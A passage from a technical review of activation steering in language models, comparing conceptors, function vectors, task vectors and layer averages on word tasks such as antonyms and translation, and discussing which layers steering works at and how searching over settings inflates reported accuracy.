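$$C = R\,(R + \alpha^{-2}I)^{-1}$$

Postmus and Abreu print the objective without the $1/n$, but their solution uses the mean, as here.

The effect of $C$ is easiest to see along the eigenvectors of $R$, a set of perpendicular directions in which the matrix only stretches or shrinks. If the mean squared activation along one of them is $\lambda_i$, the conceptor multiplies that component by

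$$c_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \alpha^{-2}}$$

This is always between 0 and 1. It is close to 1 where the activations are large and close to 0 where they are small.

#### A two-dimensional example

Suppose there are only two recorded activations, $(3, 0.5)$ and $(3, -0.5)$. The mean square is 9 in the first coordinate and 0.25 in the second. The table shows what the conceptor does to a new activation, $(2, 2)$, at three apertures.

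| Aperture | Share kept of the first coordinate | Share kept of the second | $(2, 2)$ becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.3% | 0.25% | (0.17, 0.005) |
| 1 | 90% | 20% | (1.8, 0.4) |
| 10 | 99.9% | 96% | (2.00, 1.92) |

At an aperture of 10, the conceptor leaves the vector almost unchanged, so it hardly steers. At 0.1 it is the most selective, keeping 33 times as much of the first coordinate as of the second, but it also shrinks the whole vector, so Postmus and Abreu multiply the result by a strength $\beta$.

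The right aperture depends on how large a model's activations are. Postmus and Abreu recommend 0.1 in their conclusion, but their appendix gives 0.05 as the best value for GPT-J, with a strength of 2. At 0.05, $\alpha^{-2}$ is 400, so a direction needs a mean square of 400 for the conceptor to keep half of it. When Razdan and Balamurugan used 0.05 to fit conceptors to character traits on Llama 3.1, the conceptor kept no more than about 0.2% of any direction, which made it practically a matrix of zeros.

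#### Projecting and adding

The layer average of the two activations in the example is $(3, 0)$. Adding it moves every vector by the same amount, so $(2, 2)$ becomes $(5, 2)$ and $(-2, 2)$ becomes $(1, 2)$. The second coordinate, in which the demonstrations hardly vary, does not change. The conceptor with an aperture of 1 turns the same vectors into $(1.8, 0.4)$ and $(-1.8, 0.4)$. It removes most of the second coordinate and shrinks the first slightly toward zero, so the direction of the change in the first coordinate depends on the input.

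A conceptor only multiplies what is already there, so it may seem odd that it can introduce a rule the test prompt lacks. The simplest case explains how. If all the recorded activations were equal to their average $\bar{\mathbf{h}}$, then $R$ would be $\bar{\mathbf{h}}\bar{\mathbf{h}}^{\top}$, and the formula for $C$ would give

$$C\mathbf{h} = \frac{\bar{\mathbf{h}}\cdot\mathbf{h}}{\lVert\bar{\mathbf{h}}\rVert^2 + \alpha^{-2}}\;\bar{\mathbf{h}}$$

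For any test prompt, the result is a multiple of the layer average $\bar{\mathbf{h}}$, which includes the rule. The prompt's vector $\mathbf{h}$ determines only the multiple, which should be fairly large because $\mathbf{h}$ and $\bar{\mathbf{h}}$ share the model's constant offset.

Real activations differ, so the conceptor keeps more than one direction. But the activations from 100 prompts span at most 100 of GPT-J's 4,096 dimensions, and the uncentred conceptor sets every component outside that span to zero. In this respect it is closer to Hendel and colleagues' replacement than to addition, since it discards most of what the model had computed at the colon and substitutes something that resembles a demonstration.

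At standard precision, a conceptor for GPT-J takes up 67 megabytes, compared with 16 kilobytes for a steering vector. Postmus and Abreu also note that computing a conceptor requires more recorded activations than computing an average.

### The scores on GPT-J

Postmus and Abreu compared addition and conceptors on GPT-J, each with and without mean-centring. Each figure is the best result across the layers and settings they tried, and conceptors had more settings to try.

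| Method | Antonym | Capitalise | Country-capital | English-French | Present-past |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 20.5% | 93.2% | 32.0% | 18.9% | 69.7% |
| Addition, mean-centred | 31.2% | 95.0% | 63.9% | 34.3% | 83.3% |
| Conceptor | 52.1% | 96.7% | 81.6% | 59.0% | 91.6% |
| Conceptor, mean-centred | 52.8% | 96.3% | 85.3% | 61.3% | 91.9% |

The conceptor scores highest on every task, and even without centring it beats centred addition. Most of the gaps are too large to be explained by the test's uncertainty. On capital cities, for example, the plain conceptor scores nearly 50 points higher than plain addition, although the tested countries had probably appeared in the demonstrations for both methods.

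All four methods score between 93% and 97% on capitalising, while on each of the other tasks the best and worst methods are 22 to 53 points apart. Someone who tested only capitalising would conclude that the choice of method hardly matters. Including capitalising in an average also hides some of the difference between methods. Plain addition averages 46.9% over all five tasks, but 35.3% over the four without capitalising.

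Centring doubles addition's score on the capital-cities task. It raises the conceptor's scores by at most 3.7 points, and slightly lowers its score on capitalising. This is probably because addition puts a second copy of the offset into the residual stream, whereas a conceptor scales the copy already there.

Postmus and Abreu call the vector in the "Addition" rows a function vector, but it is the layer average. Razdan and Balamurugan also describe their comparison as one with function vectors, though they state that their baseline is an average of last-token activations. Neither study tests the function vector that Todd and colleagues built from attention heads, so neither shows that conceptors beat it.

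The published scores for that vector only partly match the table. At layer 9 it scored 83.2% on capital cities and 48.2% on antonyms, close to the conceptor's scores. On French it scored 44.7%, between the conceptor and centred addition. But it scored only 19.7% on past tenses, compared with 69.7% for plain addition, and it also scored lower than plain addition on capitalising. Todd and colleagues used one fixed layer and no scaling, so much of the difference may come from the settings rather than the vectors themselves. They also counted only words that GPT-J gets right when given examples, which should have raised their scores.

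### Combining two tasks

If a vector represents a task, it might be possible to build a vector for a harder task from the vectors of simpler ones. Todd and colleagues did this for their list tasks. To name the capital of the last country in a list, for example, they combined three other vectors:

$$\mathbf{v}_{\text{last-capital}} = \mathbf{v}_{\text{last-copy}} + \mathbf{v}_{\text{first-capital}} - \mathbf{v}_{\text{first-copy}}$$

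Subtracting the vector for "copy the first item" from the vector for "name the capital of the first item" should leave something like "name the capital". Adding the vector for "copy the last item" then directs the model to the last item. The table compares this combined vector with a function vector made directly from demonstrations of the whole task, and with putting ten examples in the prompt.

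| What to do with the last item | Ten examples | Direct function vector | Combined vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give its first letter as a capital | 75% | 76% | 95% |
| Capitalise it | 91% | 64% | 76% |
| Name the country's capital | 32% | 15% | 60% |
| Name the company that makes the product | 35% | 30% | 41% |
| Put it in the past tense | 89% | 18% | 29% |
| Make it plural | 90% | 28% | 29% |
| Give its antonym | 25% | 2% | 7% |
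| Translate it into French | 45% | 16% | 6% |

The combined vector beats the direct one on seven of the eight tasks, and on three it also beats prompting with ten examples. Todd and colleagues suggest that choosing a word and transforming it may be separate operations in the model, each of which a vector can trigger. This fits the results in the top half of the table better than those in the bottom half. With examples, GPT-J gives the correct past tense or plural of the last item about 90% of the time, but with either vector it does so less than a third of the time.

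Postmus and Abreu combined two transformations of the same word. Translating a word's antonym, for instance, would turn "hot" into "froid". They built three such tasks from pairs of simpler ones, with word pairs from GPT-4o. For vectors, they took the mean of the two layer averages. For conceptors, they used an operation that Jaeger modelled on the logical AND:

$$C_1 \wedge C_2 = (C_1^{-1} + C_2^{-1} - I)^{-1}$$

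Where the two conceptors share an eigenvector, the same formula applies to the share of that direction each one keeps. If both keep 90%, the combination keeps 82%. If one keeps 90% and the other 20%, it keeps just under 20%. The combination therefore keeps most of a direction only if it matters to both tasks. Averaging two vectors instead halves any component found in only one of them.

The combined conceptor beat the averaged vectors on all three tasks. It scored higher than a harder baseline, a layer average taken from demonstrations of the whole combined task, only on antonyms with translation. On the other two tasks, collecting examples of the combined task and using the simplest method would have worked better.

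AND may work poorly when two tasks have little in common. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues measured how much the main directions of different concepts overlap, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (identical). Sentiment and political leaning overlapped by about 0.19, too little to combine usefully. Two related political topics, abortion and LGBTQ rights, overlapped by about 0.5, and their combination was more informative. These are broad concepts rather than word tasks, but the AND formula depends on overlap in the same way for both.

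### A faster and more accurate function vector

*Fast & Faithful Function Vectors* (Pham, Segeler and colleagues, 2026) addresses two weaknesses in the original method for building function vectors. The original method is slow because it needs a separate run of the model for each head and each prompt. It also adds up the outputs of heads from different layers and inserts the total at one layer, although in a normal run each head writes to the residual stream at its own layer.

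To choose heads, they run the model once, then work backwards from the right answer to estimate how much each part of the computation contributed to it. They do this with AttnLRP, a form of gradient-based attribution. Their prompts contain an instruction, such as "Find the antonym", instead of examples, and they mark by hand the words that define the task. A head scores highly if its attention to those words contributed a lot to the answer. They keep the top 20 heads, 2–3.5% of the total in their models.

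The new method replaces hundreds of runs with one forward and one backward pass. On a single graphics card, it processed about 1,340 prompts a minute, compared with about three for the old method, an average speed-up of roughly 500 times.

To steer the model, they put each head's average output back at that head's own position in the model, so they don't have to choose a layer for the summed vector.

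Both changes improved accuracy in all three models tested, which were instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B. The test covered 47 tasks, and the prompt contained only the query. Choosing heads by attribution raised average accuracy by up to 19.4 percentage points, and spreading the edit over the heads' own positions raised it by up to 15.6.

Choosing heads by attribution improves accuracy only when one set of heads has to serve all the tasks. In that setting, only the heads chosen by attribution worked at all for capitalising and translation in Llama 3.2 3B. When Pham and colleagues chose a separate set of heads for each task, the old selection method was about as accurate as attribution, though attribution still took far less compute.

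Many of the remaining errors were marking errors. Pham and colleagues checked all 41 antonyms that their best method got wrong. In 17 cases the model had given a synonym of the reference answer, such as "bad" for "evil". In nine more it had produced a prefix such as "non", which could have been the start of a valid answer. They count only the other 15 as real failures, which puts accuracy at 96%. A few of their decisions are generous. For example, they accept "anti" as the opposite of "fascism", which presumably leads to "anti-fascism", although the reference answer is "democracy".

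The demonstration on a full sentence is less convincing. Given "I love Yellowstone National Park", the model with the older function vector replied in English. With the new method, it wrote "Me too!" and continued in Spanish with a question about whether the reader likes Yellowstone. The vector came from a translation task, but the model switched to Spanish without translating the sentence.

### The methods side by side on newer models

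For a long time, no study compared all these methods directly. *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators* (Xiong, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested task vectors, function vectors and conceptors on four recent models, using the same eight demonstrations for each method and 32 further prompts to choose the settings. The table gives the results for English-French translation and for plurals, on 128 test words each.

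| Model | Task | Eight examples | Task vector | Function vector | Conceptor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | French | 69.5% | 43.8% | 0.0% | 38.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | Plural | 73.4% | 49.2% | 18.0% | 50.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | French | 68.8% | 49.2% | 36.7% | 49.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | Plural | 82.8% | 64.8% | 53.9% | 60.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | French | 66.4% | 30.5% | 39.8% | 28.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Plural | 75.8% | 71.1% | 63.3% | 1.6% |
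| Llama 3.1 8B | French | 71.1% | 53.1% | 64.1% | 47.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Plural | 82.8% | 75.0% | 63.3% | 41.4% |

No method is best in every row. On French, function vectors lead in both Llama models but fail completely in Qwen3 4B. Task vectors, the simplest of the three to make, are at or near the top in most rows. Conceptors lead outright in only one row, by two words out of 128. On plurals in Llama 3.2 3B, the conceptor scores 1.6%, below the 3.9% the model scores without steering.

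The GPT-J table compares conceptors with the layer average, not with the methods tested here, so these results don't contradict it. But the large lead conceptors have on GPT-J doesn't show how they compare with other methods on current models. The extreme scores also look more like failures of particular settings than facts about the methods. A conceptor that gets half the plurals right in one small model and almost none in another may have the wrong aperture or layer. In-context vectors, a fourth method in the comparison, stayed close to the unsteered score on all these tests.

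Xiong and colleagues also propose a method of their own, the task operator, which both multiplies and adds. They start from an exact identity for attention heads. If $\mathbf{u}$ is a head's output when the prompt contains demonstrations, and $\mathbf{u}'$ is what the output would be if the head ignored them, then

$$\mathbf{u} = w\,\mathbf{u}' + \mathbf{b}$$

The number $w$ is the share of the head's attention that goes to tokens outside the demonstrations, and $\mathbf{b}$ is what the head retrieves from the demonstrations. Xiong and colleagues record $w$ and $\mathbf{b}$ for every head, average them over a set of prompts, and apply them when the model runs without demonstrations. The input word still affects the result through $\mathbf{u}'$.

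On French translation, the task operator scores between 67% and 72% in the four models, within about two and a half points of the score with eight examples. On plurals it scores between 71% and 81%. It edits every layer and several token positions, so it changes far more of the computation than a single vector does. On these two tasks, however, nearly all of the benefit in Qwen3 4B came from editing the fixed parts of the prompt, such as the word "Output" and its colon. Accuracy there fell to zero when either the formula's scaling or its addition was used alone.

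Researchers have moved from GPT-J to newer model families, including Llama 3.2 and Qwen3, but not to larger models. The largest model in any of these studies is still the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 that Todd and colleagues steered in 2023.

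## At which layers does steering work, and why there?

In a layer sweep, accuracy usually rises and then falls with depth. Steering in the first few layers does little, the best layers tend to lie between a third and a half of the way through the model, and the effect nearly disappears beyond about two thirds of the way. Several studies have found this pattern, but the best layer varies with the task, the method and the model.

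### The shape of the curve

Todd and colleagues added function vectors at each layer of GPT-J, GPT-NeoX and three sizes of Llama 2. In all five models, the vectors worked best in the early and middle layers. Accuracy then dropped at around layers 20 to 25 of 40 in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, and after layer 48 of 80 in the 70-billion-parameter version. The drop was sharpest in the largest models, which function vectors also steered best.

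The main results come from steering at a single layer about a third of the way through each model: layer 9 of 28 in GPT-J, 15 of 44 in GPT-NeoX and 26 of 80 in the largest Llama 2. This depth was chosen because it worked well in practice, and it is not the measured peak for each task.

The layer at which accuracy rises depends on the method. Function vectors have a strong effect in fairly early layers. Layer averages and conceptors need slightly later ones, and Postmus and Abreu found them most effective at layers 9 to 16 in GPT-J and 10 to 30 in GPT-NeoX. The GPT-J range doesn't simply reflect which layers they tested. Part of their appendix lists only layers 9 to 16, a range they took from the earlier function-vector work, but they also report results up to layer 19.

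One reason to expect this difference is that researchers add the same function vector at every layer they test, but compute each layer average from the layer where they add it. The function vector's curve therefore shows where the model can use information about the task. The layer average's curve also depends on whether the activations at that layer already contain that information.

On some tasks, accuracy has no clear peak across the layers. When GPT-J had to pick an item out of a list, accuracy with a function vector stayed fairly level across the layers. On four other tasks, including synonyms and matching athletes to their sports, the vector had little effect at any layer.

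### Best layers by task and model

The table gives the best layers for several methods and models. The function-vector rows show the layer Todd and colleagues chose, and the other GPT-J and GPT-NeoX rows come from Postmus and Abreu. The last three rows, from Nadaf's study of newer models, are averages over tasks.

| Model | Method and task | Best layers | Share of depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (28 layers) | Function vector, all tasks | 9 | 32% |
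| GPT-J | Layer average, all tasks | 12–14 | 43–50% |
| GPT-J | Conceptor, most tasks | 12–14 | 43–50% |
| GPT-J | Conceptor, past tense | 14–17 | 50–61% |
| GPT-J | Conceptor, capitalise | 9–19 | 32–68% |
| GPT-NeoX (44 layers) | Function vector, all tasks | 15 | 34% |
| GPT-NeoX | Layer average, all tasks | 12–16 | 27–36% |
| GPT-NeoX | Conceptor, all tasks | 15 | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) | Mean difference, 12 tasks | 11.4 | 36% |
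| Gemma 2 9B (42 layers) | Mean difference, 12 tasks | 21.3 | 51% |
| Mistral 7B (32 layers) | Mean difference, 12 tasks | 13.2 | 41% |

In GPT-J, the conceptor for capitalising works well across 11 layers, while the one for past tenses has a narrower peak that comes later than for most tasks. Steering at layer 9 would therefore work well for capitalising but poorly for past tenses. This may partly explain why function vectors, which Todd and colleagues added at layer 9, reached only 19.7% on past tenses.

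Todd and colleagues also tested adding each attention head's average output at that head's own layer, instead of adding the whole function vector at one layer. Accuracy on bare prompts stayed about the same for most of the six tasks, but it fell for French translation and rose for past tenses. Both versions used the same heads, so the single-layer version's low past-tense score came at least partly from where the vector was added.

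In the appendix of Nadaf's paper, the best layer averages 11.4 across tasks for the base version of Llama 3.1, 11.5 for the instruction-tuned version, and higher for Mistral and Gemma. These averages are in the same part of the network as the peaks in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX. The paper's abstract gives a much earlier range for newer models, layers 2 to 8, but that range fits only some tasks.

Steering works best at early layers for some tasks, such as naming capital cities, where the best layer in Llama averages 6.5 in the base model and 5.2 in the instruction-tuned one. Plurals also peak early, at 8.0 in the base model, while antonyms peak at 11.0. The average over all tasks is 11.4, so the remaining tasks must average above 12. Past tenses peak at 13.8 in the instruction-tuned model.

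These averages are less precise than the decimals suggest. Nadaf picked the best layer separately for each of eight prompt wordings, using 50 test prompts for each, and averaged the results. On plurals, six of the eight wordings reached 100% accuracy in base Llama, so several layers may have tied for best. If the program kept the first of the tied layers, the average would be too early. The prompts also name the task, unlike GPT-J's bare prompts, and this could shift the peak too.

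### Does the layer explain 9.5% versus 29.2%?

Todd and colleagues report 9.5% accuracy for the layer average at layer 9 of GPT-J, but Jorgensen and colleagues report 29.2% at layer 15. Both figures are averages over the same six tasks, with bare prompts and no centring. Jorgensen and colleagues also used Todd and colleagues' datasets and evaluation method.

The steering strength may also have differed, so layer 15 is not necessarily a better place to steer. Todd and colleagues used a strength of 1. Jorgensen and colleagues multiplied their vectors by 3 to 80 in experiments on stories and toxic comments, but they give no strength for the word tasks.

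Steering strength affects accuracy. Postmus and Abreu tried eight strengths from 0.5 to 5 at each layer of GPT-J. Accuracy averaged across layers was highest at strengths of 2, 3 and 4, and a strength of 2 was enough to reach peak accuracy on every task. If Jorgensen and colleagues used a strength of 2 or more, some of their higher accuracy came from the strength.

The same sweep gives another reason to doubt that the layer accounts for everything. With the strength tuned, addition worked best at layers 9 to 14, a range that includes layer 9 and stops just short of layer 15. We would expect the reverse if layer 15 were much better. Some researchers add the vector before a layer and others after it, so a difference in numbering might explain a shift of one layer, but not six.

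The layer probably matters even when the strength stays the same. Todd and colleagues' layer average reached 24.3% on antonyms at layer 12. At layer 9, the six tasks averaged 9.5%, so their scores add up to only 57 percentage points. If antonyms had scored 24.3% there too, the other five tasks would have averaged about 6.5%, hardly above the 5.5% that GPT-J averages without steering. It seems more likely that antonyms scored lower at layer 9.

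The layer and the strength therefore both seem to contribute, but the two published averages aren't enough to determine how much each contributes. Measuring that would require testing layers 9 and 15, each at strengths of 1 and 2, on the same test words, which takes only four runs per task.

### Why is the peak in the middle?

At least four explanations are possible, and more than one may be right, because the rise and the fall of the curve can have different causes. The table shows what each predicts.

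| Explanation | Part of the curve it explains | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Later layers have to carry out the task | the fall | late steering fails at any strength |
| The residual stream grows and outweighs the vector | the fall | a vector scaled up in step with the stream works late too |
| The shared offset hides the task | either | mean-centring flattens the curve |
| The activations don't contain the task at first | the rise | a vector taken from a middle layer works when added earlier |

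#### Later layers have to carry out the task

A steering vector for antonyms can't contain the answer, because the same vector has to turn "big" into "small" and "small" into "big". Todd and colleagues show this with a short argument. Suppose that the vector $\mathbf{v}$ worked by moving the representation of a word directly to that of its opposite. Then

$$\mathbf{w}_{\text{big}} + \mathbf{v} = \mathbf{w}_{\text{small}} \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbf{w}_{\text{small}} + \mathbf{v} = \mathbf{w}_{\text{big}}$$

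Adding the two equations gives $2\mathbf{v} = 0$, so the vector would have to be zero. The vector must instead work by changing what later layers do with the word. Inserting the vector near the end of the model leaves too few layers to compute the opposite.

The effect of function vectors falls sharply, to almost nothing, in late layers. Todd and colleagues take this as evidence that the vectors do more than raise the scores of certain output words. A vector that only raised those scores should work at any depth, including the last layer, because the residual stream would carry it to the output unchanged. Todd and colleagues contrast function vectors with the word offsets that Merullo and colleagues studied in 2023, which act directly on the output word. Those offsets work best in late layers and have little or no effect in early ones.

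The differences between tasks also partly fit this explanation. Capitalising a word or changing its tense should take less computation than recalling a capital city, so a model should be able to start the task at a later layer. In GPT-J, steering for past tenses peaks later than for most tasks, and steering for capitalising still works at layer 19. In the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1, the best layer for past tenses is more than eight layers after the best layer for capital cities. The early peak for plurals in base Llama doesn't fit, though ties between layers might explain it.

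Results from the logit lens, which passes an intermediate activation through the model's own output layer to see which words it makes most likely, are consistent with this. Nadaf compared the best layer for steering with the first layer at which the right answer was readable, meaning among the top ten words for at least 10% of prompts. The answer became readable a median of 12 layers after the best steering layer, and at most 26 layers after. For plurals in base Llama, steering worked best at layer 8, and the answer became readable at layer 24. But Nadaf measured readability in runs without steering, so the gap shows how late the model normally forms its answer and only suggests how many layers a steered model needs.

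Nadaf also used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of the model into another, to look for the important layers. One run used a vector from the same prompt wording as the test, and the other used one from a different wording. On tasks with high recovery, patching first recovered half of the lost accuracy at layers 12 to 18 in base Llama, 22 to 36 in Gemma and 14 to 22 in Mistral. On average, the best layers for steering lie just before these ranges, which Nadaf takes as evidence that the vectors act at particular bottlenecks.

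This evidence is weaker than it looks because some agreement between the two measurements is built in if both runs use the same test prompt. The runs are then identical up to the layer where the vector is added, so patching can't recover anything before that layer. The two measurements also disagree in instruction-tuned Llama, where the best steering layer averages 11.5 but recovery comes at layers 24 to 32.

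#### The residual stream may outgrow the vector

Each layer adds to the residual stream, so the stream may become larger with depth. A vector of fixed length would then make up a smaller share of it:

$$\text{relative size} = \frac{\beta\,\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert}{\lVert\mathbf{h}_\ell\rVert}$$

Suppose the vector has length 10 and $\beta = 1$. If the stream has length 50 at an early layer and 200 at a late one, the vector's relative size falls from 20% to 5%. Each layer rescales the stream before using it, so the vector would have less influence when added at the late layer, even if the later layers could still carry out the task.

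This could account for some of the fall in function-vector curves, since Todd and colleagues add the same unscaled vector at every layer. It also weakens their argument from the late layers, because a vector that acted directly on the output words would have less effect there too. The fall is abrupt in the largest models, which suggests another cause, since gradual growth should produce a gradual decline. However, accuracy can exaggerate a decline because an answer counts only if it is the model's top choice.

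The growth explanation works less well for layer averages. Each average is taken from the layer where it is added, so it grows along with the residual stream, and at $\beta = 1$ it is about as large as the activation it is added to. Postmus and Abreu also searched for the best strength at each layer, and addition in GPT-J still peaked at layers 12 to 14. That search isn't a perfect test, because raising the strength of an uncentred average enlarges its offset as well as its task component.

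Nadaf's difference vectors are a better test because most of the offset cancels out in them. With their strength tuned over values up to 5, the best layers were still around the middle of the network. Growth alone therefore can't explain the peak, unless late layers need strengths well above 5.

The topic test in Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, does not settle this question. They steered GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model from 2019, towards the subject of weddings. Their vector was the difference between the activations for the word "weddings" and those for a blank prompt. Steering already worked at the first layer, was most effective at layer 6 and then declined. They took the vector from the same layer where they added it, so the vector and the residual stream both changed with depth, and either change could have caused the decline.

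Steering at late layers may fail because the added vector is too small relative to the residual stream, or because the remaining layers can't use it. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher could add the same function vector at each layer, scaled to a constant fraction of the residual stream's norm. If late steering still failed, the cause would be the remaining layers' inability to use the vector.

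#### The shared offset does not explain the curve

The constant offset in a layer's average activation could by itself produce a peak in accuracy if it obscured the task more at some layers than at others. If so, mean-centring should help most at the layers where the offset is strongest.

Jorgensen and colleagues measured the offset as the average cosine similarity between pairs of activations from unrelated text. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Without an offset, the average should be close to zero. It was well above zero in GPT-J and much lower in the Llama 2 models.

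Centring helped at only some layers of GPT-J, and changes in cosine similarity from layer to layer did not predict which ones. These measurements therefore give no evidence that the offset determines where accuracy peaks.

#### The activations have to contain the task first

Attention heads move information about the rule from the examples to the final colon over many layers. If a researcher records the colon's activation at too early a layer, the steering vector will contain little information about the task.

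The results for GPT-J at layer 9 support this. The function vector scores 57.5% on bare prompts, while the layer average scores only 9.5%. The function vector's score shows that GPT-J can use information about the tasks at this depth and has enough layers left to carry them out. The layer average's low score must therefore come from what the average contains.

Output from later attention heads may be what the average at layer 9 is missing. The ten heads that Todd and colleagues chose include one in layer 12 and one in layer 24. The function vector includes their output, but the average at layer 9 can't, because neither head has run by then. An average from layer 15 would include the output of the head in layer 12.

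GPT-NeoX fits the same pattern. Its most influential heads are in layers 10 to 20 of 44, which is earlier relative to model depth than in the other models. Layer averages also work best relatively earlier in GPT-NeoX than in GPT-J, at layers 12 to 16. This could be a coincidence, since only two models are being compared.

Some information about the task is already present at layer 9, though, since the same average works well on shuffled-label prompts, which also contain clues about the task.

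The wedding experiment can't explain the decline, but it helps show why early layers work poorly for word tasks. Turner and colleagues took their vector from a prompt that contained the topic word, so the model didn't have to work anything out from examples. If early layers do poorly on word tasks because the necessary information isn't available yet, a vector like this should work from almost the first layer, and it did. However, the experiment used a different model and a different kind of vector, and it counted any completion with a wedding-related word as a success.

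A more direct test would vary the layer where the vector is recorded separately from the layer where it is added. A researcher could record averages at layers 3, 9, 15 and 21 of GPT-J and add each of them at all four layers. If the average from layer 15 worked well when added at layer 9, the weak result at layer 9 would come from recording too early. If averages from every layer failed at layer 21, the cause would be adding them too late. Postmus and Abreu record and steer at the same layer, as does Nadaf, so their sweeps can't separate these two effects.

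## How should the layer and strength be chosen, and how does the search affect the score?

A researcher who tries many layers and strengths gets many accuracies and usually reports one of them. The three common ways to pick it can give quite different scores for the same steering method.

### Three ways to choose

The simplest way to choose the layer is to use a fixed rule, such as steering a third of the way through the model, as Todd and colleagues did with function vectors. This requires no search, and scores on a new task don't affect the choice. But a layer may suit one method better than another. Layer 9 of GPT-J, for example, suits function vectors better than it suits the layer-average method.

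A researcher can also score each setting on separate calibration words and evaluate only the best one on the test words. Hendel and colleagues chose their layers this way.

In the third practice, the researcher tries every setting on the test words and reports the highest score. Postmus and Abreu report their GPT-J scores for addition and conceptors this way, to show how well each method does when well tuned. However, the top-scoring setting usually owes its score partly to chance, so the reported score tends to be too high.

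### Layer and strength depend on each other

Finding the best layer first and then the best strength at that layer can miss the best combination of the two, as the made-up accuracies below illustrate.

| | Strength 1 | Strength 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 9 | 30% | 32% |
| Layer 14 | 20% | 50% |

A researcher who compares the layers at strength 1 picks layer 9, then raises the strength to 2 and ends up with 32% accuracy. This search never tests the best setting, which reaches 50%.

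To avoid this, Postmus and Abreu tried every combination. They tested addition at eight strengths per layer. For conceptors, they tested six strengths with each of four apertures (0.001, 0.0125, 0.05 and 0.1), or 24 pairs per layer. The table shows which values worked best.

| Model | Method | Best strength | Best aperture |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | Addition | 2, 3 or 4 | none needed |
| GPT-NeoX | Addition | 1.5 or 2 | none needed |
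| GPT-J | Conceptor | 2 | 0.05 on every task |
| GPT-NeoX | Conceptor | 1 | 0.0125 for capitals, 0.1 for French, 0.05 for the rest |

For GPT-J, the same pair of conceptor settings was best on every task, so a researcher could tune them on one task and reuse them on the others. They don't carry over to GPT-NeoX, where the best conceptor strength is half as large.

The formula for conceptors shows why their settings depend on the layer as well. If the mean squared activation along a direction is $\lambda$, steering with aperture $\alpha$ and strength $\beta$ multiplies that direction by

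$$\beta\,\frac{\lambda}{\lambda + \alpha^{-2}} = \beta\,\frac{\lambda\alpha^2}{1 + \lambda\alpha^2}$$

The aperture and the size of the activations affect the result only through the product $\lambda\alpha^2$. With $\alpha = 0.05$, $\beta = 2$ and $\lambda = 400$, the product is 1 and the direction keeps its original size. If the activations are twice as large at a later layer, $\lambda$ becomes 1,600 and the same settings enlarge the direction by 60%. Halving the aperture would bring the direction back to its original size. A conceptor tuned at one layer may therefore be badly tuned for another, even on the same task.

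### Why the best of many scores is too high

Suppose 224 settings all have a true accuracy of 50%, and a researcher tests each on 32 words. The average setting gets 16 words right, but the luckiest gets about 24, so the researcher reports an accuracy of about 75%.

The size of this error depends on the number of settings $N$ and the standard error SE of a single score. If all the settings are equally good and their errors are independent and roughly normal, the highest score exceeds the true accuracy by about

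$$\text{bias} \approx \text{SE} \times \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{N - 0.375}{N + 0.25}\right)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard errors on the normal curve. Over GPT-J's 28 layers, the grid has $28 \times 8 = 224$ settings for addition and $28 \times 24 = 672$ for conceptors. The formula gives a bias of 2.77 standard errors for addition and 3.11 for conceptors. Tripling the number of settings adds only about a third of a standard error, because the bias grows very slowly with $N$.

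The number of test words matters much more, as the next table shows for a true accuracy of 50%.

| Independent test words | Standard error | Bias, 224 settings | Bias, 672 settings | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 8.8 points | 24.5 points | 27.5 points | 3.0 points |
| 197 | 3.6 points | 9.9 points | 11.1 points | 1.2 points |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 4.4 points | 4.9 points | 0.5 points |

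The larger grid gives conceptors an unfair advantage of about half a point with 1,000 words and three points with 32. With 32 words, both scores are also too inflated to be of much use in judging the methods.

These figures are close to a worst case, for two reasons. First, most settings in a real grid are clearly worse than the best, so they are unlikely to score highest by luck. Second, every setting is tested on the same words. A word that is hard at a strength of 2 is probably hard at 2.5 as well, so the errors in the scores are correlated. If the correlation between any two settings' errors is $\rho$, the bias is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$, so a correlation of 0.75 would halve every bias in the table.

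The bias may also affect the results for newer models. Nadaf used 50 test prompts to choose the best layer and strength for each prompt wording. If the reported accuracies come from those same prompts, a search over 32 layers at a single strength could inflate a score near 50% by up to 14.6 points. Averaging the scores for the eight wordings wouldn't remove the bias, because each score is a maximum.

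### Can the search explain the lead of conceptors?

On GPT-J, the plain conceptor beats plain addition by 22 to 50 points on four of the five tasks that Postmus and Abreu report. An advantage of half a point from the larger grid can't explain gaps of that size. On the capital cities task, the short list of countries raises the possible advantage to 1.2 points, which is still too small to explain a gap of almost 50.

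The calculation assumes that the search covered all 28 layers. If it covered only layers 9 to 16, there were 64 settings for addition and 192 for conceptors. The difference in bias is then 0.38 standard errors instead of 0.34, so the conclusion stays the same.

Capitalising is the exception, because with mean-centring the conceptor leads by only 1.3 points. Luck in the search and in the choice of test words could explain a gap that small.

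A larger search can also raise the score by finding a setting that is actually better. This probably doesn't explain the gap either. The best strengths for addition lie well inside the grid's range, so a wider search would have gained little. The conceptor's search was, if anything, less complete. For French in GPT-NeoX, the best aperture was 0.1, the largest value in the grid, so a larger one might have done better.

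The lead over addition in GPT-J is therefore real, though the scores are probably a little high. Testing the chosen settings on new words would show how inflated they are.

### Keeping the calibration words separate

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, use a cleaner design. They steered Qwen2.5 7B to form past tenses and Llama 3.1 8B to translate English into Spanish, and divided the prompts for each task into four groups with no overlap:

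| Purpose | Prompts |
|---|---|
| Building the function vector | 45 |
| Choosing the layer and strength | 32 |
| First evaluation | 128 |
| Main experiment | 64 |

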